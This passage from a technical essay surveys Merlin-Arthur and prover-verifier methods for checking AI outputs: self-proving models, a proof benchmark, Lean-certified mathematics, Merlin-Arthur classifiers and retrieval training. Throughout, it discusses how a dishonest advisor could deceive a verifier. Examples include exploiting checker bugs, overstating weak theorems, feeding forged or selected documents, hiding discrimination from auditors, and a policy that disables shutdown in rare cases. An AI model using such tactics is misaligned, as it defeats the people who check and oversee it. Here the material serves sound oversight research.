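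Arthur can protect a group by drawing a separate sample from it, but he may not know which group to sample. A second prover with opposing interests, as in *Refereed Learning* (2025), could point him to a case he would probably never draw himself. Under cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can also hide flaws in it that no efficient test will find. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) avoid relying on average accuracy by training a model to prove each answer it gives.

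### Changed conditions

The guarantee also covers only the population from which Arthur drew his sample. If the clinics buy a machine that gives higher readings, the old cut-offs may flag many healthy patients. If several rules pass today, an advisor who expected the change could choose the one that will do worst on the new machine.

Ngo and Kim's certificates help here because each user checks the rule on their own data. A clinic with the new machine can test the published answers on its own patients. If the answers pass, the rule is very likely valid for those patients, even if Merlin used a different population. But the test requires patients with known diagnoses and readings from the new machine, so the clinic can't run it before the change. A certificate from an honest Merlin may also fail when the populations differ, and the clinic then needs a new rule.

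These limits matter for a proposal that Goldwasser and colleagues made in the first version of their paper, from April 2020, and left out of the September revision. They suggested using PAC verification to check an AI system's policy, its rule for how to act, before anyone activates the system. People would rate how good or bad various hypothetical actions were, so nobody would have to write down a formula for human values. The verifier would use a sample of these ratings to check that the policy was close to the best in its class.

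But even the best policy in the class might be unacceptable, and the ratings would have to cover the situations the system will actually meet. A policy that behaved well in all but one in a million of those situations could also pass, even if in that one it disabled people's means of shutting it down.

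## Language models as provers before a fixed checking program

A clinic that verifies a prediction rule learns how often the rule is right on average, but a patient wants to know whether her own diagnosis is right. Amit and colleagues describe the same problem for a student who asks a language model an algebra question. Even if he knows that the model scores 90 percent on algebra tests, he can't tell from the score whether the answer he got is wrong. An explanation in plain English may not help, because the model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer. Amit and colleagues therefore train "self-proving" models, which prove each answer to a fixed checking program.

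Arthur is ordinary code that people wrote for one kind of question, and they can prove mathematically that its method is sound. Merlin is a neural network. The classical theory assumes that an honest Merlin makes no mistakes, but a trained network does, so it may give the right answer and still fail to prove it.

### Soundness for every question, success on average

The checking program receives a question x and the model's answer y, exchanges messages with the model, and accepts or rejects the answer. As before, soundness means that for every question and every model, the program accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s.

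Amit and colleagues define a model's verifiability as the probability that the program accepts its answer to a question drawn at random from some population. If the verifiability is β, the model answers at least a fraction β − s of those questions correctly. High accuracy does not guarantee high verifiability, because a model can answer every question correctly without giving a proof that the program accepts.

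A model that is nearly perfect at each step can still have low verifiability. If it recognizes Arthur's graph 95 percent of the time in each round of the blind test for graphs, it passes 24 rounds in a row only 29 percent of the time.

A user whose program rejects an answer can ask the model again or try another model, but each attempt is another chance for the program to accept a wrong answer. If s is one in a million, the chance that the program accepts a wrong answer at least once in 100 attempts is at most one in 10,000.

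### Proving a greatest common divisor

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 212 and 159 it is 53. The model's proof is a pair of whole numbers, here 1 and −1, and the program makes two checks:

1. The pair produces the answer: 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53.
2. The answer divides both numbers: 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53.

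No wrong answer can pass both checks. An answer that passes the first is a sum of multiples of the two numbers, so the greatest common divisor divides it and it can't be smaller than that divisor. An answer that passes the second is a common divisor, so it can't be larger than the greatest one. An answer of 1 fails the first check, because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. An answer of 51 fails the second, because 51 does not divide 212. The soundness error is therefore zero, and the proof is an ordinary certificate.

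The pair is often harder to find than in this example. For 46 and 39, the answer is 1, and one valid pair is −11 and 13. The usual method, Euclid's algorithm, finds it by repeated division with remainder:

- 7 = 46 − 39
- 4 = 39 − 5 × 7 = −5 × 46 + 6 × 39
- 3 = 7 − 4 = 6 × 46 − 7 × 39
- 1 = 4 − 3 = −11 × 46 + 13 × 39

### Training a model to prove its answers

In transcript learning, the trainer collects conversations that the checking program accepted and trains the model to reproduce the prover's part token by token (a token is a small unit of text, here usually a single digit). To produce these conversations, the trainer needs either an honest prover that runs in reasonable time or a way to construct questions from known solutions. For example, the prime factors of p − 1 help to prove that p is prime, but they are hard to find when p is large. The trainer can instead choose the factors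 first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. Choosing 2, 3, 5 and 7 gives 211, which is prime. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such examples may learn patterns specific to the program that generated them instead of a general skill.

Transcript learning increases the chance that the model reproduces a recorded conversation exactly. This chance is never higher than the verifiability, because the program accepts every recorded conversation and may accept others. For 212 and 159, the pair 4 and −5 is also a valid proof, since 848 − 795 = 53, but a model gets no credit for it if the transcript contains 1 and −1. Amit and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a number of transcripts proportional to C²/ε² is enough to reach a verifiability of 1 − ε, where C is the number of tokens in the conversation. Conversations ten times as long could therefore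 require 100 times as many transcripts. One condition is that the training problem is concave, meaning it has no separate peaks where training could get stuck. Neural networks generally don't meet this condition.

The second method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, needs no recorded proofs. The model answers a random question and tries to prove its answer. If the program accepts, the trainer makes every token the model sent more likely, and otherwise changes nothing. On average, this moves the model in the direction that raises its verifiability fastest. But the model must already succeed some of the time, because it gets no training signal from failed proofs. Amit and colleagues therefore train the model on recorded proofs first, then switch to verifier feedback. They describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train large language models, as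 an implementation of their method.

Training on the program's verdicts rewards whatever the program accepts. If a bug in the program lets a false proof through, training will also reinforce any conversation that exploits the bug.

The experiments ran a small network (6.3 million parameters) on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. The table shows how often the network answered correctly and how often it also proved its answer.

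| Training | Correct | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verdicts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model trained on plain transcripts gave a correct answer without a valid proof for 38.5 percent of the pairs. Adding the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm to the transcripts reduced this to 2.6 percent. The model also proved answers for pairs that needed more steps than the transcripts showed, so it had not merely learned to copy out those steps. Training on verdicts took more than a month on one graphics processor to raise the share of answers a model proved from less than half to 78.3 percent, while each run with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes.

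Arthur can quickly find a greatest common divisor with Euclid's algorithm, so he doesn't need a neural network for it. This case shows that a model can learn to prove its answers, but the model needed millions of training examples to learn this one skill. Amit and colleagues would have to train a separate model for each new kind of question.

### MERLIN-BENCH

Shu and colleagues released MERLIN-BENCH in November 2026 to test whether general-purpose models can prove harder claims without special training. The benchmark consists of the 100 test cases they gave to AI agents, drawn from 15 kinds of problem in three tiers.

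In the first tier, with 36 cases, the model sends a single certificate. One problem is to find the most that a network of pipes can carry from a source to a destination. If the answer is 200 units, the certificate contains a routing that delivers 200, which proves that the network can carry that much. It also contains a set of pipes that everything has to pass through, with a total capacity of 200, which proves that the network can't carry more.

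The second tier has 40 multi-round cases across six protocols, including the blind test for graphs, sum-check, and the layered circuit protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. Each protocol has a soundness error below 2^−23, or about one in 8.4 million. Five never reject a prover that plays correctly, and the sixth rejects one less than once in 10 billion runs, so chance almost never explains a model's failure.

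The 24 cases in the third tier use the existing tools Lean, Dafny (which checks that programs meet their specifications), and DRAT (a format for proofs that a logical formula has no solution).

A program generates each case around a hidden structure that makes the case solvable. A sum-check case has up to 400 rounds, far too many for the model to compute its messages by adding up every term, so it has to find a faster method. The model can write and run code, but it has only ten minutes and one attempt.

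Shu and colleagues kept a case only if OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could solve it when given the hidden structure and a reference solution, and at least one weaker model failed without them. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model could prove whatever claim a user brings. The table shows one run per model.

| Model | One certificate (36) | Several rounds (40) | Existing tools (24) | Total (100) |
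|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude 5 Opus | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 | 12 | 8 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16 | 10 | 9 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 |
| GLM 5.3 | 17 | 9 | 6 | 32 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 18 | 8 | 5 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

Shu and colleagues repeated the test only for Sol and Terra. Over three runs, Sol passed an average of 62.0 cases, including 21.0 of the 40 with several rounds, while Terra passed 41.3, including 9.3 of those 40. The three-case gap between Sol and Claude 5 Opus is too small to rank them on one run each. The agent program also affects the score, since DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36 with one program and 32 with another.

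The ten models include none from Google, and they were not the strongest available. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) shows that OpenAI was already using a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, as a point of comparison in September, when it said that an unreleased model was significantly more capable than Astra. The test included neither model, so the scores may understate what an advisor could prove at the end of 2026.

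### Why the models failed

Shu and colleagues examined one run each of Sol and Terra on the 40 multi-round cases. Sol had found a suitable method in eight of its 16 failures, but Terra had done so in only seven of its 31.

They separately counted faults in following the protocol, such as sending a badly formed message, losing track of the conversation, or opening files outside the permitted folder. Sol made such faults in seven of its failed runs and Terra in 18. A run can have both a protocol fault and a wrong method, so correcting these faults would not have made every run succeed. Sol's failed runs lasted 532 seconds on average, close to the 600-second limit, while its successful runs averaged 269 seconds. More time might therefore have helped in some cases.

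Merlin's strength in these tests came largely from the programs he could write and run. On 18 cases with certificates, Sol passed 12 when it could run code and 2 when it could not, while Terra passed 10 with code and 2 without. On 18 easier cases, which known algorithms solve quickly, Sol, Terra and the smaller Luna each passed at least 17 when they could run code.

Shu and colleagues also gave Terra three kinds of advice on the 40 multi-round cases, which it had passed nine times without any:

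- Practical advice, such as saving Arthur's messages and leaving time for the final submission, raised the number of passes to 14.
- A general direction, such as "look for an invariant" in the graph cases, left it at nine. Terra found a suitable method more often but failed to turn it into a complete proof.
- An explanation of how the case was built, with a strategy for solving it, raised it to 22.

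The last result is the least relevant to a real user, because someone who needs help with a problem usually cannot describe its hidden structure to the advisor.

A model can also learn from earlier attempts without changing its parameters. Shu and colleagues had models write study guides based on their work on the first two tiers, then tested the models on 48 cases with Lean, Dafny and DRAT. Terra passed 36 percent with a guide that wasn't based on any attempts, 43 percent with a guide based on its own attempts, and 51 percent with one based on Sol's. Sol improved from 65 to 73 percent, but its results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. On two outside benchmarks, the guides changed scores by at most five percentage points, and one score fell slightly.

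### A machine-checked proof from November 2026

Mathematicians already use certificate checking for proofs that AI systems write. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic published a proof, written by an internal Claude research model, that settles a question Leslie Valiant posed in 1979 about the permanent, which counts the ways to pair up dancers in the protocol of Lund and colleagues. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc, while the better-known determinant is ad − bc. Fast methods exist for computing the determinant of a large table. But Claude proved that no method built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. Computer scientists write this result as VP ≠ VNP. OpenAI published its own proof on the same day.

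The paper has about 70 pages. According to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*, the accompanying formal proof has about 73,000 lines of Lean. In Merlin-Arthur terms, the theorem is the claim, the Lean code is the certificate, and Arthur is Lean's kernel, the small program that checks the code. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers.

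The same method works for proofs that nobody could read. Three days earlier, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude's help. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The organization that develops Lean ran the proof through the checker and said a day after the announcement that it had "full confidence" in it.

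### Whether the formal statement says what people meant

As in Wyeth's plan, someone still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that Anthropic says this in its documentation for the VP ≠ VNP proof.

Small omissions can make a statement nearly worthless. For example, someone who wants a program to find the greatest common divisor might specify only that its output must divide both inputs. A program that always outputs 1 meets this specification, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. Contradictory premises are worse because they make every conclusion provable, as in a theorem about numbers that are both even and odd. Lean also has conventions that differ from a textbook's. It defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied from a book may mean something different in Lean.

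Checking that a theorem was translated correctly into Lean takes far less reading than checking its proof. When OpenAI released ten mathematical results in August 2026, it listed the formal name and location of each main theorem. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, checking the translation means reading 12 statements instead of 249 pages. But a statement depends on its definitions, so the reader has to check those as well. If the definition of a computation in the VP ≠ VNP proof had allowed additions but left out multiplication, the theorem would have been easy to prove and of no interest. On Lean's public leaderboard, a program likewise verifies submitted solutions, while new problems go through a separate review.

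Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, built this division into a protocol. One copy of GPT-5 writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language and another looks for errors. The first copy then translates the proof into Lean, a person compares the premises and conclusion of the two versions, and Lean checks the formal proof. If neither the person nor Lean makes a mistake, the formal proof is valid even if the models made errors. The informal proof may still be wrong, because nobody has compared the steps between its premises and conclusion with the formal version. The protocol therefore gives less protection to readers who want to understand why the theorem is true than to those who only want to know whether it is true.

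Translation was still the slow step in November 2025, when Le Duc and Liberti reported that it took much longer than they had expected. They asked readers not to treat any of their proofs as correct until it was complete. Models have since taken over much of that work. NDTV reports that Claude translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days in 2026, largely on its own. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Le Duc and Liberti see a particular danger in this step, because people tend to trust anything labelled "formally certified" and may overlook a mismatch.

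Public descriptions of a theorem can also overstate what was formally proved. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that a model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the paper and Lean code that followed narrowed the claim to the case where a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. An advisor that wanted to mislead Arthur could prove a weak theorem and describe it as a strong one. Arthur is safer if he writes the formal statement himself, as Wyeth's principal does, before asking for a proof.

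Outside mathematics, it may be impossible to write a complete statement of what a proof should establish. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, separates proofs that an output meets a written specification from proofs that it is correct about the world, and attempts only the first kind. In one experiment, an AI agent could act on files only after Lean had confirmed that the action met written conditions. The system blocked 67 percent of the unsafe actions that Koomullil inserted, compared with 28 percent for a simple list of forbidden patterns. The other third got through because the written conditions did not cover what made them unsafe.

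### Whether the checking program is sound

Lean's kernel can accept a proof that doesn't establish its theorem. Lean lets an author mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry" and carry on as if it were proved. It also lets the author add axioms, and someone who adds the axiom that 0 equals 1 can prove anything. Koomullil therefore counts a certificate as valid only if the kernel accepts it and a second check finds no unfinished steps and no axioms other than Lean's three standard ones and any assumptions the author has openly declared. Lean can print the axioms that a theorem depends on, so this check is quick.

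The kernel is also software, and Lean has had bugs. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and, as Hindustan Times explains, a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. This protects well against accidents. A hostile advisor would search for bugs deliberately, but it would need a single invalid proof that every version Arthur uses would accept.

Checking programs for other protocols have usually had less scrutiny. The soundness bounds in MERLIN-BENCH are theorems about the protocols, but an AI agent wrote the code that implements those protocols. The agent confirmed that each program rejected some invalid proofs, and human reviewers focused on whether the tests were valid rather than on the details of the code. The benchmark asked models to prove only true claims, so its scores provide no evidence of how well the programs resist a model that is trying to get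 a false claim accepted.

Shu and colleagues propose a future version in which the model would try to prove both a claim and its negation in separate sessions, and would score only if the program accepted exactly one. Nobody would need to know the answer in advance, so the cases could include open problems, such as whether a certain highly regular graph with 99 vertices exists. Because one of the two claims must be false, accepting both would almost certainly mean that the checking code has a bug. This test would expose a bug that a model exploits whenever it can, but not one that it exploits only to prove false claims that serve its goals.

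## Merlin-Arthur training for classifiers and document-based answers

Nobody can write a checking program like Lean's kernel for the claim that a photograph shows a boat. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, therefore train a neural network to play Arthur. Arthur sees only a small part of each photograph, chosen by one of two provers. Merlin tries to lead Arthur to the right answer, while a hostile prover called Morgana tries to lead him to a wrong one. Arthur isn't told which prover chose the part, and he may answer "don't know".

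The purpose is to let people see what a classifier bases its decisions on. If Arthur recognizes a boat from a few pixels, a person can look at the same pixels. But this only helps if those pixels have something to do with boats, and Merlin and Arthur can get every answer right using pixels that don't.

### How Merlin and Arthur can cheat

Suppose half of the photographs show a boat and half show an island, and all of them contain sea and sky. Merlin could show Arthur a patch of sea whenever there is a boat and a patch of sky whenever there is an island. Arthur would always be right, although neither patch is evidence of a boat or an island. Training alone can lead the two networks to this code, because training rewards right answers and the code is one way to get them.

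Morgana exploits the code by showing Arthur the sky from a photograph of a boat, so he answers "island". After training has penalized him for enough of these mistakes, he answers "don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin then has to show him the boat or the island itself. Arthur can rely on these objects because Morgana can't find an island in a photograph of a boat.

Arthur must judge each part separately, whereas in a debate he judges them together. Suppose class A contains the number pairs (3, 4) and (5, 6), and class B contains (3, 2) and (5, 4), so 3, 4 and 5 each occur in both classes. In a debate, Merlin and Morgana each show Arthur one number from the same pair. If Merlin always shows the smaller number, Arthur can always be right by picking the pair with the largest total that fits everything he has seen. This rule fails when he sees only Morgana's number, because she can show him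 the 4 from (3, 4) and he then wrongly picks (5, 4).

### From two measured rates to a guarantee

Wäldchen and colleagues measure two rates on labelled test cases:

- Completeness is the share of cases in which Arthur names the right class when Merlin picks the part.
- Soundness is the share of cases in which Arthur does not name a wrong class when Morgana picks the part. "Don't know" counts as a success.

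In a classical protocol, soundness holds for every claim and every prover. Here it is an average over test cases against one particular Morgana.

The theorem uses these rates to bound the precision of the parts Merlin shows. A part's precision is the share of photographs containing it that belong to the same class as the photograph Merlin took it from. It is 50 percent for the patch of sea and 100 percent for the boat. Precision is hard to measure directly because a part large enough to identify a boat rarely occurs in a second photograph.

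Let ε_c be the share of cases in which Arthur fails to name the right class with Merlin, and ε_s the share in which he names the wrong class with Morgana, each taken for the class where it is higher. If the two classes are equally common, the average precision of Merlin's parts is at least

1 − ε_c − rε_s / (1 − ε_c + rε_s), where r = κ/α.

The quantities κ and α describe the data and the relative strength of the provers. In the example with sea and sky, both are 1. Arthur never fails with Merlin and always fails with Morgana, so the bound is 50 percent, which is exactly right. If ε_c is 5 percent, ε_s is 2 percent and r is 1, the bound is 92.9 percent. With two equally common classes, identifying a photograph's class takes one bit of information, and at this bound the parts Merlin shows supply at least 0.63 bits on average.

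Even if the parts Merlin chooses have an average precision of 95 percent, as many as a quarter of them could have a precision of 80 percent or lower.

### A weak Morgana and an awkward dataset

The relative success rate, α, compares how well the two provers find the parts that Merlin uses. Some of these parts also occur in photographs of the other class, where Morgana could use them to fool Arthur. If she succeeds there only a tenth as often as Merlin does in the right class, α is 0.1. In the numerical example, this raises r to 10 and lowers the bound from 92.9 to 77.6 percent. Morgana therefore has to be about as good as Merlin, though not perfect. When each case has only 14 attributes and Merlin shows seven, she can try all 3,432 combinations.

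The other quantity, κ, is the asymmetric feature correlation. It is large when certain parts are spread over many cases in one class but crowded into a few cases in the other. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate it with pictures of fish and fruit:

- Class A has six pictures with a different fish in each, and one picture with six different fruits.
- Class B has six pictures with one of those fruits in each, and one picture with all six fish.

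Each fish and each fruit occurs once in each class, so seeing one doesn't help Arthur identify the class. But Merlin can show a fish for class A and a fruit for class B. This strategy fails only for the two crowded pictures, which are also the only ones where Morgana can fool Arthur. Both error rates are therefore one in seven. With 100 fish and 100 fruits, they fall to about 1 percent, while the precision stays at 50 percent.

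In that larger example κ is 100, so the theorem guarantees a precision of only 49 percent. Someone who assumed that κ was 1 would conclude that the precision was at least 98 percent. Nobody knows how to calculate κ for a large collection of photographs. κ can't exceed the number of different parts in a single case, but if Merlin may show any set of pixels, that number grows exponentially with the size of the image.

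*Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) shows that finding such a pattern in a given dataset can be as hard for a dishonest Merlin and Arthur as finding the k people in a social network with the most friendships among them. The proof turns each person into a photograph outside the class and each friendship into two photographs inside it. Those two share an honest part that occurs nowhere else and a deceptive part that also occurs in both friends' photographs. Merlin wants to use deceptive parts as often as possible, but each one lets Morgana fool Arthur on both friends' photographs, and Arthur may fail on only k of the people's photographs. The best deception therefore uses the k people with the most friendships among them.

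No polynomial-time algorithm can find the best deception in every dataset unless P = NP. Under a further conjecture about dense groups hidden in random networks, no such algorithm can always get within a factor of roughly m^(1/8) of the best deception, where m is the number of possible parts. Ignoring constants, that factor is less than 6 when m is a million, so the theorem does not rule out a method that always finds a deception at least a sixth as effective as the best one. Wäldchen notes that the result covers only the hardest datasets, and that neural networks classify well in practice even though classification is also hard in the worst case. An advisor that supplied the dataset as well as Merlin and Arthur could also plant such a hidden pattern in the data.

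### Hiding discrimination from an auditor

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the method on census records. They trained Arthur to accept only men, let Merlin show him one of 12 attributes per person, and penalized Merlin for showing the person's sex. When they trained without regard to soundness, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur still discriminated. With soundness of at least 90 percent, Merlin went back to showing the person's sex. A heavier penalty made him hide it again, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45 percent, close to chance.

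The researchers had removed marital status and family relationship from the records because both correlate strongly with sex. When they left these attributes in, Merlin could use them to tell Arthur a person's sex. Morgana can expose an arbitrary code but not a real correlation in the data.

In a second test, on pairs of handwritten digits, the bound stayed below the measured precision in every setup, assuming that κ and α were small constants. It was close to the measured precision when Merlin showed larger parts of the image and far too low when he showed very small ones.

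Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require classifiers of this kind for decisions such as hiring. An auditor would use her own Morgana to measure soundness, then look at the attributes Merlin shows. Her Morgana would need about as much computing power as the company's Merlin; otherwise α would be small and the measured soundness would mean little.

### Playing the game with concepts

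This game works poorly on pixels because large images offer too many choices and people find a scattered set of pixels hard to interpret. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026) first convert each image into a list of concepts, such as the objects in it and their colours, using a separate pretrained network that stays fixed during training. They tried two such networks, one that discovers objects with little supervision and one based on CLIP, which matches images with text. Merlin and Morgana each pick a few concepts, and Arthur sees only those.

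Many earlier concept-based classifiers just add up a weighted score for each concept. They can't learn a rule such as "exactly one of these two objects is present", because each object counts for the class when it is alone and against it when the other is also present. Arthur can learn such rules because he is a nonlinear network. Turan and colleagues report that their system outperforms earlier concept-based classifiers and the pixel version of the game on large, logically complex images. It also relies less on shortcuts, such as recognizing an object by its usual background.

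The theorem extends to many classes if each is treated as a yes-or-no question. But Turan and colleagues acknowledge that κ and α cannot in general be estimated from data, and they use the theorem to motivate the design rather than to certify their results. The game also does not cover the concept extractor. If the extractor reports a wheel that isn't in the image, Merlin can show Arthur that concept, and a person who reads the explanation will believe the image contains a wheel.

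### Training a language model to use its documents

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation to have a language model answer questions from their own documents. A search program retrieves passages that seem relevant to a question, and the model is supposed to answer from them. The model may instead answer from memory or guess, so a correct answer doesn't show whether it used the passages.

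Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding Hallucinations*, adapted the game to this problem, with the language model as Arthur. Merlin and Morgana are not networks here. They are two ways of hiding sentences, based on Arthur's current probabilities:

1. The program hides one sentence of the document at a time and records how likely Arthur then is to give the right answer, a wrong answer or a refusal.
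2. Merlin hides the 60 percent of sentences whose removal leaves the right answer most likely. Morgana hides the 60 percent whose removal leaves a wrong answer most likely.
3. Arthur answers the question three times, from the original document, Merlin's version and Morgana's version.
4. Training moves him towards the right answer on the first two. On Morgana's version it accepts either the right answer or a refusal, because she sometimes leaves enough evidence in place.
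5. The program repeats this with new examples and the updated Arthur, for 200 training steps.

In *Bounding Hallucinations*, a later article for the company Aleph Alpha, Parcalabescu gives the example of a buyer who reports a defect by signed letter 15 working days after finding it. The contract allows ten, so the notice is late. Morgana hides the ten-day clause and leaves the clause requiring written notice. A model that only looks for a relevant rule answers that the notice is on time because the letter is in writing. A well-trained Arthur answers that the document doesn't settle the question.

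### Changes in refusal and use of evidence

Deiseroth and colleagues (revised January 2026) tested three small models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on three sets of questions: SQuAD 2.0, where one passage holds the answer; HotpotQA, where the model must combine several facts; and TriviaQA, where the retrieved text is often noisy. The table gives soundness, the share of Morgana's versions on which the model answered correctly or refused to answer. The table covers only questions that the model answers correctly from the full document.

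| Questions and model | Before training | Ordinary training | Merlin-Arthur training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, Llama 1B | 89% | 84% | 96% |
| SQuAD 2.0, Llama 3B | 83% | 78% | 97% |
| SQuAD 2.0, Qwen 4B | 92% | 84% | 98% |
| HotpotQA, Llama 1B | 35% | 26% | 90% |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3B | 51% | 28% | 92% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen 4B | 39% | 24% | 92% |
| TriviaQA, Llama 1B | 95% | 91% | 91% |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3B | 62% | 95% | 93% |
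| TriviaQA, Qwen 4B | 91% | 92% | 85% |

The gain is largest on HotpotQA, which has no unanswerable questions, so ordinary training includes no cases where the model should refuse. Morgana creates such cases without anyone having to label them. On TriviaQA, the new method did no better than ordinary training, and for one model it did clearly worse. Accuracy on the original documents stayed within three percentage points of ordinary training throughout.

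The models also relied more on the right sentences. On one HotpotQA question that needed two sentences, the smallest model used neither before training, one after ordinary training and both after Merlin-Arthur training. Before training, hiding nearly the whole document made the right answer more likely again, because the models then answered from memory. This stopped after Merlin-Arthur training.

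Deiseroth and colleagues summarize the results in a score called the explained information fraction. They count each answer as right or wrong, so it carries at most one bit of information, and use the theorem to calculate how much of that bit must have come from the document. An effective error rate of 5 percent gives a score of 0.71, and 20 percent gives 0.28. The models scored between 0 and 0.45 after ordinary training and between 0.29 and 0.62 after Merlin-Arthur training.

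These scores should get less weight than the rates they are supposed to summarize. On TriviaQA, the smallest model had 99 percent completeness and 91 percent soundness after both kinds of training, yet its score was 0.03 after one and 0.29 after the other. On SQuAD, the same model had 98 percent completeness and 89 percent soundness before training. The formula gives a score of about 0.47 for those rates, but the published score is 0.

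### The later tests

Parcalabescu describes a larger version of the study, with four models of up to 32 billion parameters and five sets of questions. Only a refusal counts as a success on Morgana's version, since a model that still gives the right answer may have memorized it. When the evidence was insufficient, the models gave wrong answers 18 to 20 percentage points less often than after ordinary training.

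Aleph Alpha also tried the method on German environmental law. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on very different data, judged from the case file of a hydrogen pipeline whether the project met each of 100 legal conditions. For 22 of them, the file did not contain the answer. The model recognized 20 of these, compared with 11 for the same model without Merlin-Arthur training. Of four commercial models tested in August 2026, three recognized 16 each, and Claude Opus 5 recognized 6.

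The smaller model gave five wrong verdicts in all, while Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate overall, gave 15. Opus 4.8 was therefore right on at most 85 conditions. The smaller model was no more accurate, so it must have refused to judge at least ten conditions that the file did settle. A lawyer may well prefer those refusals to ten wrong verdicts. The test was small, and the developer ran it on its own method, with one answer per condition from each model.

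### What Morgana does not test

The score assumes that κ and α are both close to 1. Deiseroth and colleagues argue that patterns like the fish and fruit are rare in ordinary documents, and that Morgana is as strong as Merlin because both use the same search. Parcalabescu adds that the search agrees closely with an exhaustive check of every possible selection of sentences. This agreement is good evidence about how well Morgana can hide sentences, but it doesn't bound κ.

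A weak Morgana can make the score too low or too high, although Parcalabescu also writes that she can only make it too low. If she leaves the decisive sentence in place, Arthur answers correctly, the stricter test counts that answer as a failure, and the score comes out too low. But if she hides the decisive sentence and overlooks a misleading combination of the others, Arthur refuses and the score comes out too high. Suppose a thorough Morgana could fool him on 20 percent of documents and a weak one fools him on only 2 percent. With a completeness of 95 percent and κ equal to 1, the evaluator would report a precision of at least 92.9 percent, when the 20 percent rate supports a lower bound of only 77.6 percent.

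Morgana can only hide text, so high soundness doesn't show that Arthur would resist an advisor that inserted false sentences, forged documents or wrote persuasive arguments for wrong answers. The score is also an average over test questions, so a user can't use it to check whether the model took a particular answer from the document.

An answer that comes entirely from the document can still be wrong if the document is wrong or incomplete. Deiseroth and colleagues warn that the model will treat misinformation in its sources as proof. If an advisor changes "ten working days" to "thirty" in the supplier's contract, Arthur will find the clause, apply it correctly and tell the buyer that the notice is in time. If the parties later extended the deadline to 12 days, then to 20, then cut it back to ten, the advisor can get the same result without forging anything by giving Arthur only the second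 amendment, which set the deadline at 20.

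## Training a verifier to judge written solutions

In the document tests, Morgana could only hide sentences. An advisor that writes its own arguments could do more, for example by sending a mathematical solution that contains one wrong step. Lean would find the mistake in a formal proof, but nobody can write a program that reliably checks solutions in ordinary language. In a prover-verifier game, a neural network called the verifier learns to check these solutions by practising on the output of another network, the prover, which learns to convince it.

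### Why the verifier has to commit first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. The prover sends one message, and the verifier answers the question. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that is wrong. If the right answer is "yes", both networks gain from a clear proof, as completeness requires. If it is "no", the prover looks for a message that fools the verifier, and the verifier has to learn to resist it, as soundness requires.

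Whether the verifier learns a good rule depends on who chooses a strategy first. In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its own strategy. A player that commits first also accounts for the other's best possible reply. Anil and colleagues compared all eight orders in which the two players can choose their strategies and learn the question.

| Order | Does equilibrium guarantee completeness and soundness? | What can go wrong |
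|---|---|---|
| The verifier commits before the prover and before seeing the question (2 orders) | Yes | – |
| Both commit at once, then see the question | No | The verifier ignores the prover, and neither gains by changing alone |
| The prover commits, then the verifier, then they see the question | No | The prover sends only noise |
| The verifier sees the question before it commits (4 orders) | No | The verifier picks the rule "always give this answer" |

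A prover that commits first sends noise because its training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier gives to "yes". This penalty rises steeply when the probability is low. Suppose half the right answers are "yes". If the messages contain no information, the verifier can only give "yes" a probability of 50 percent every time, and the prover's average penalty is 0.69. If the messages are informative, the verifier might give "yes" a probability of 90 percent in half the cases and 10 percent in the rest. The average probability is still 50 percent, but the average penalty is 1.20.

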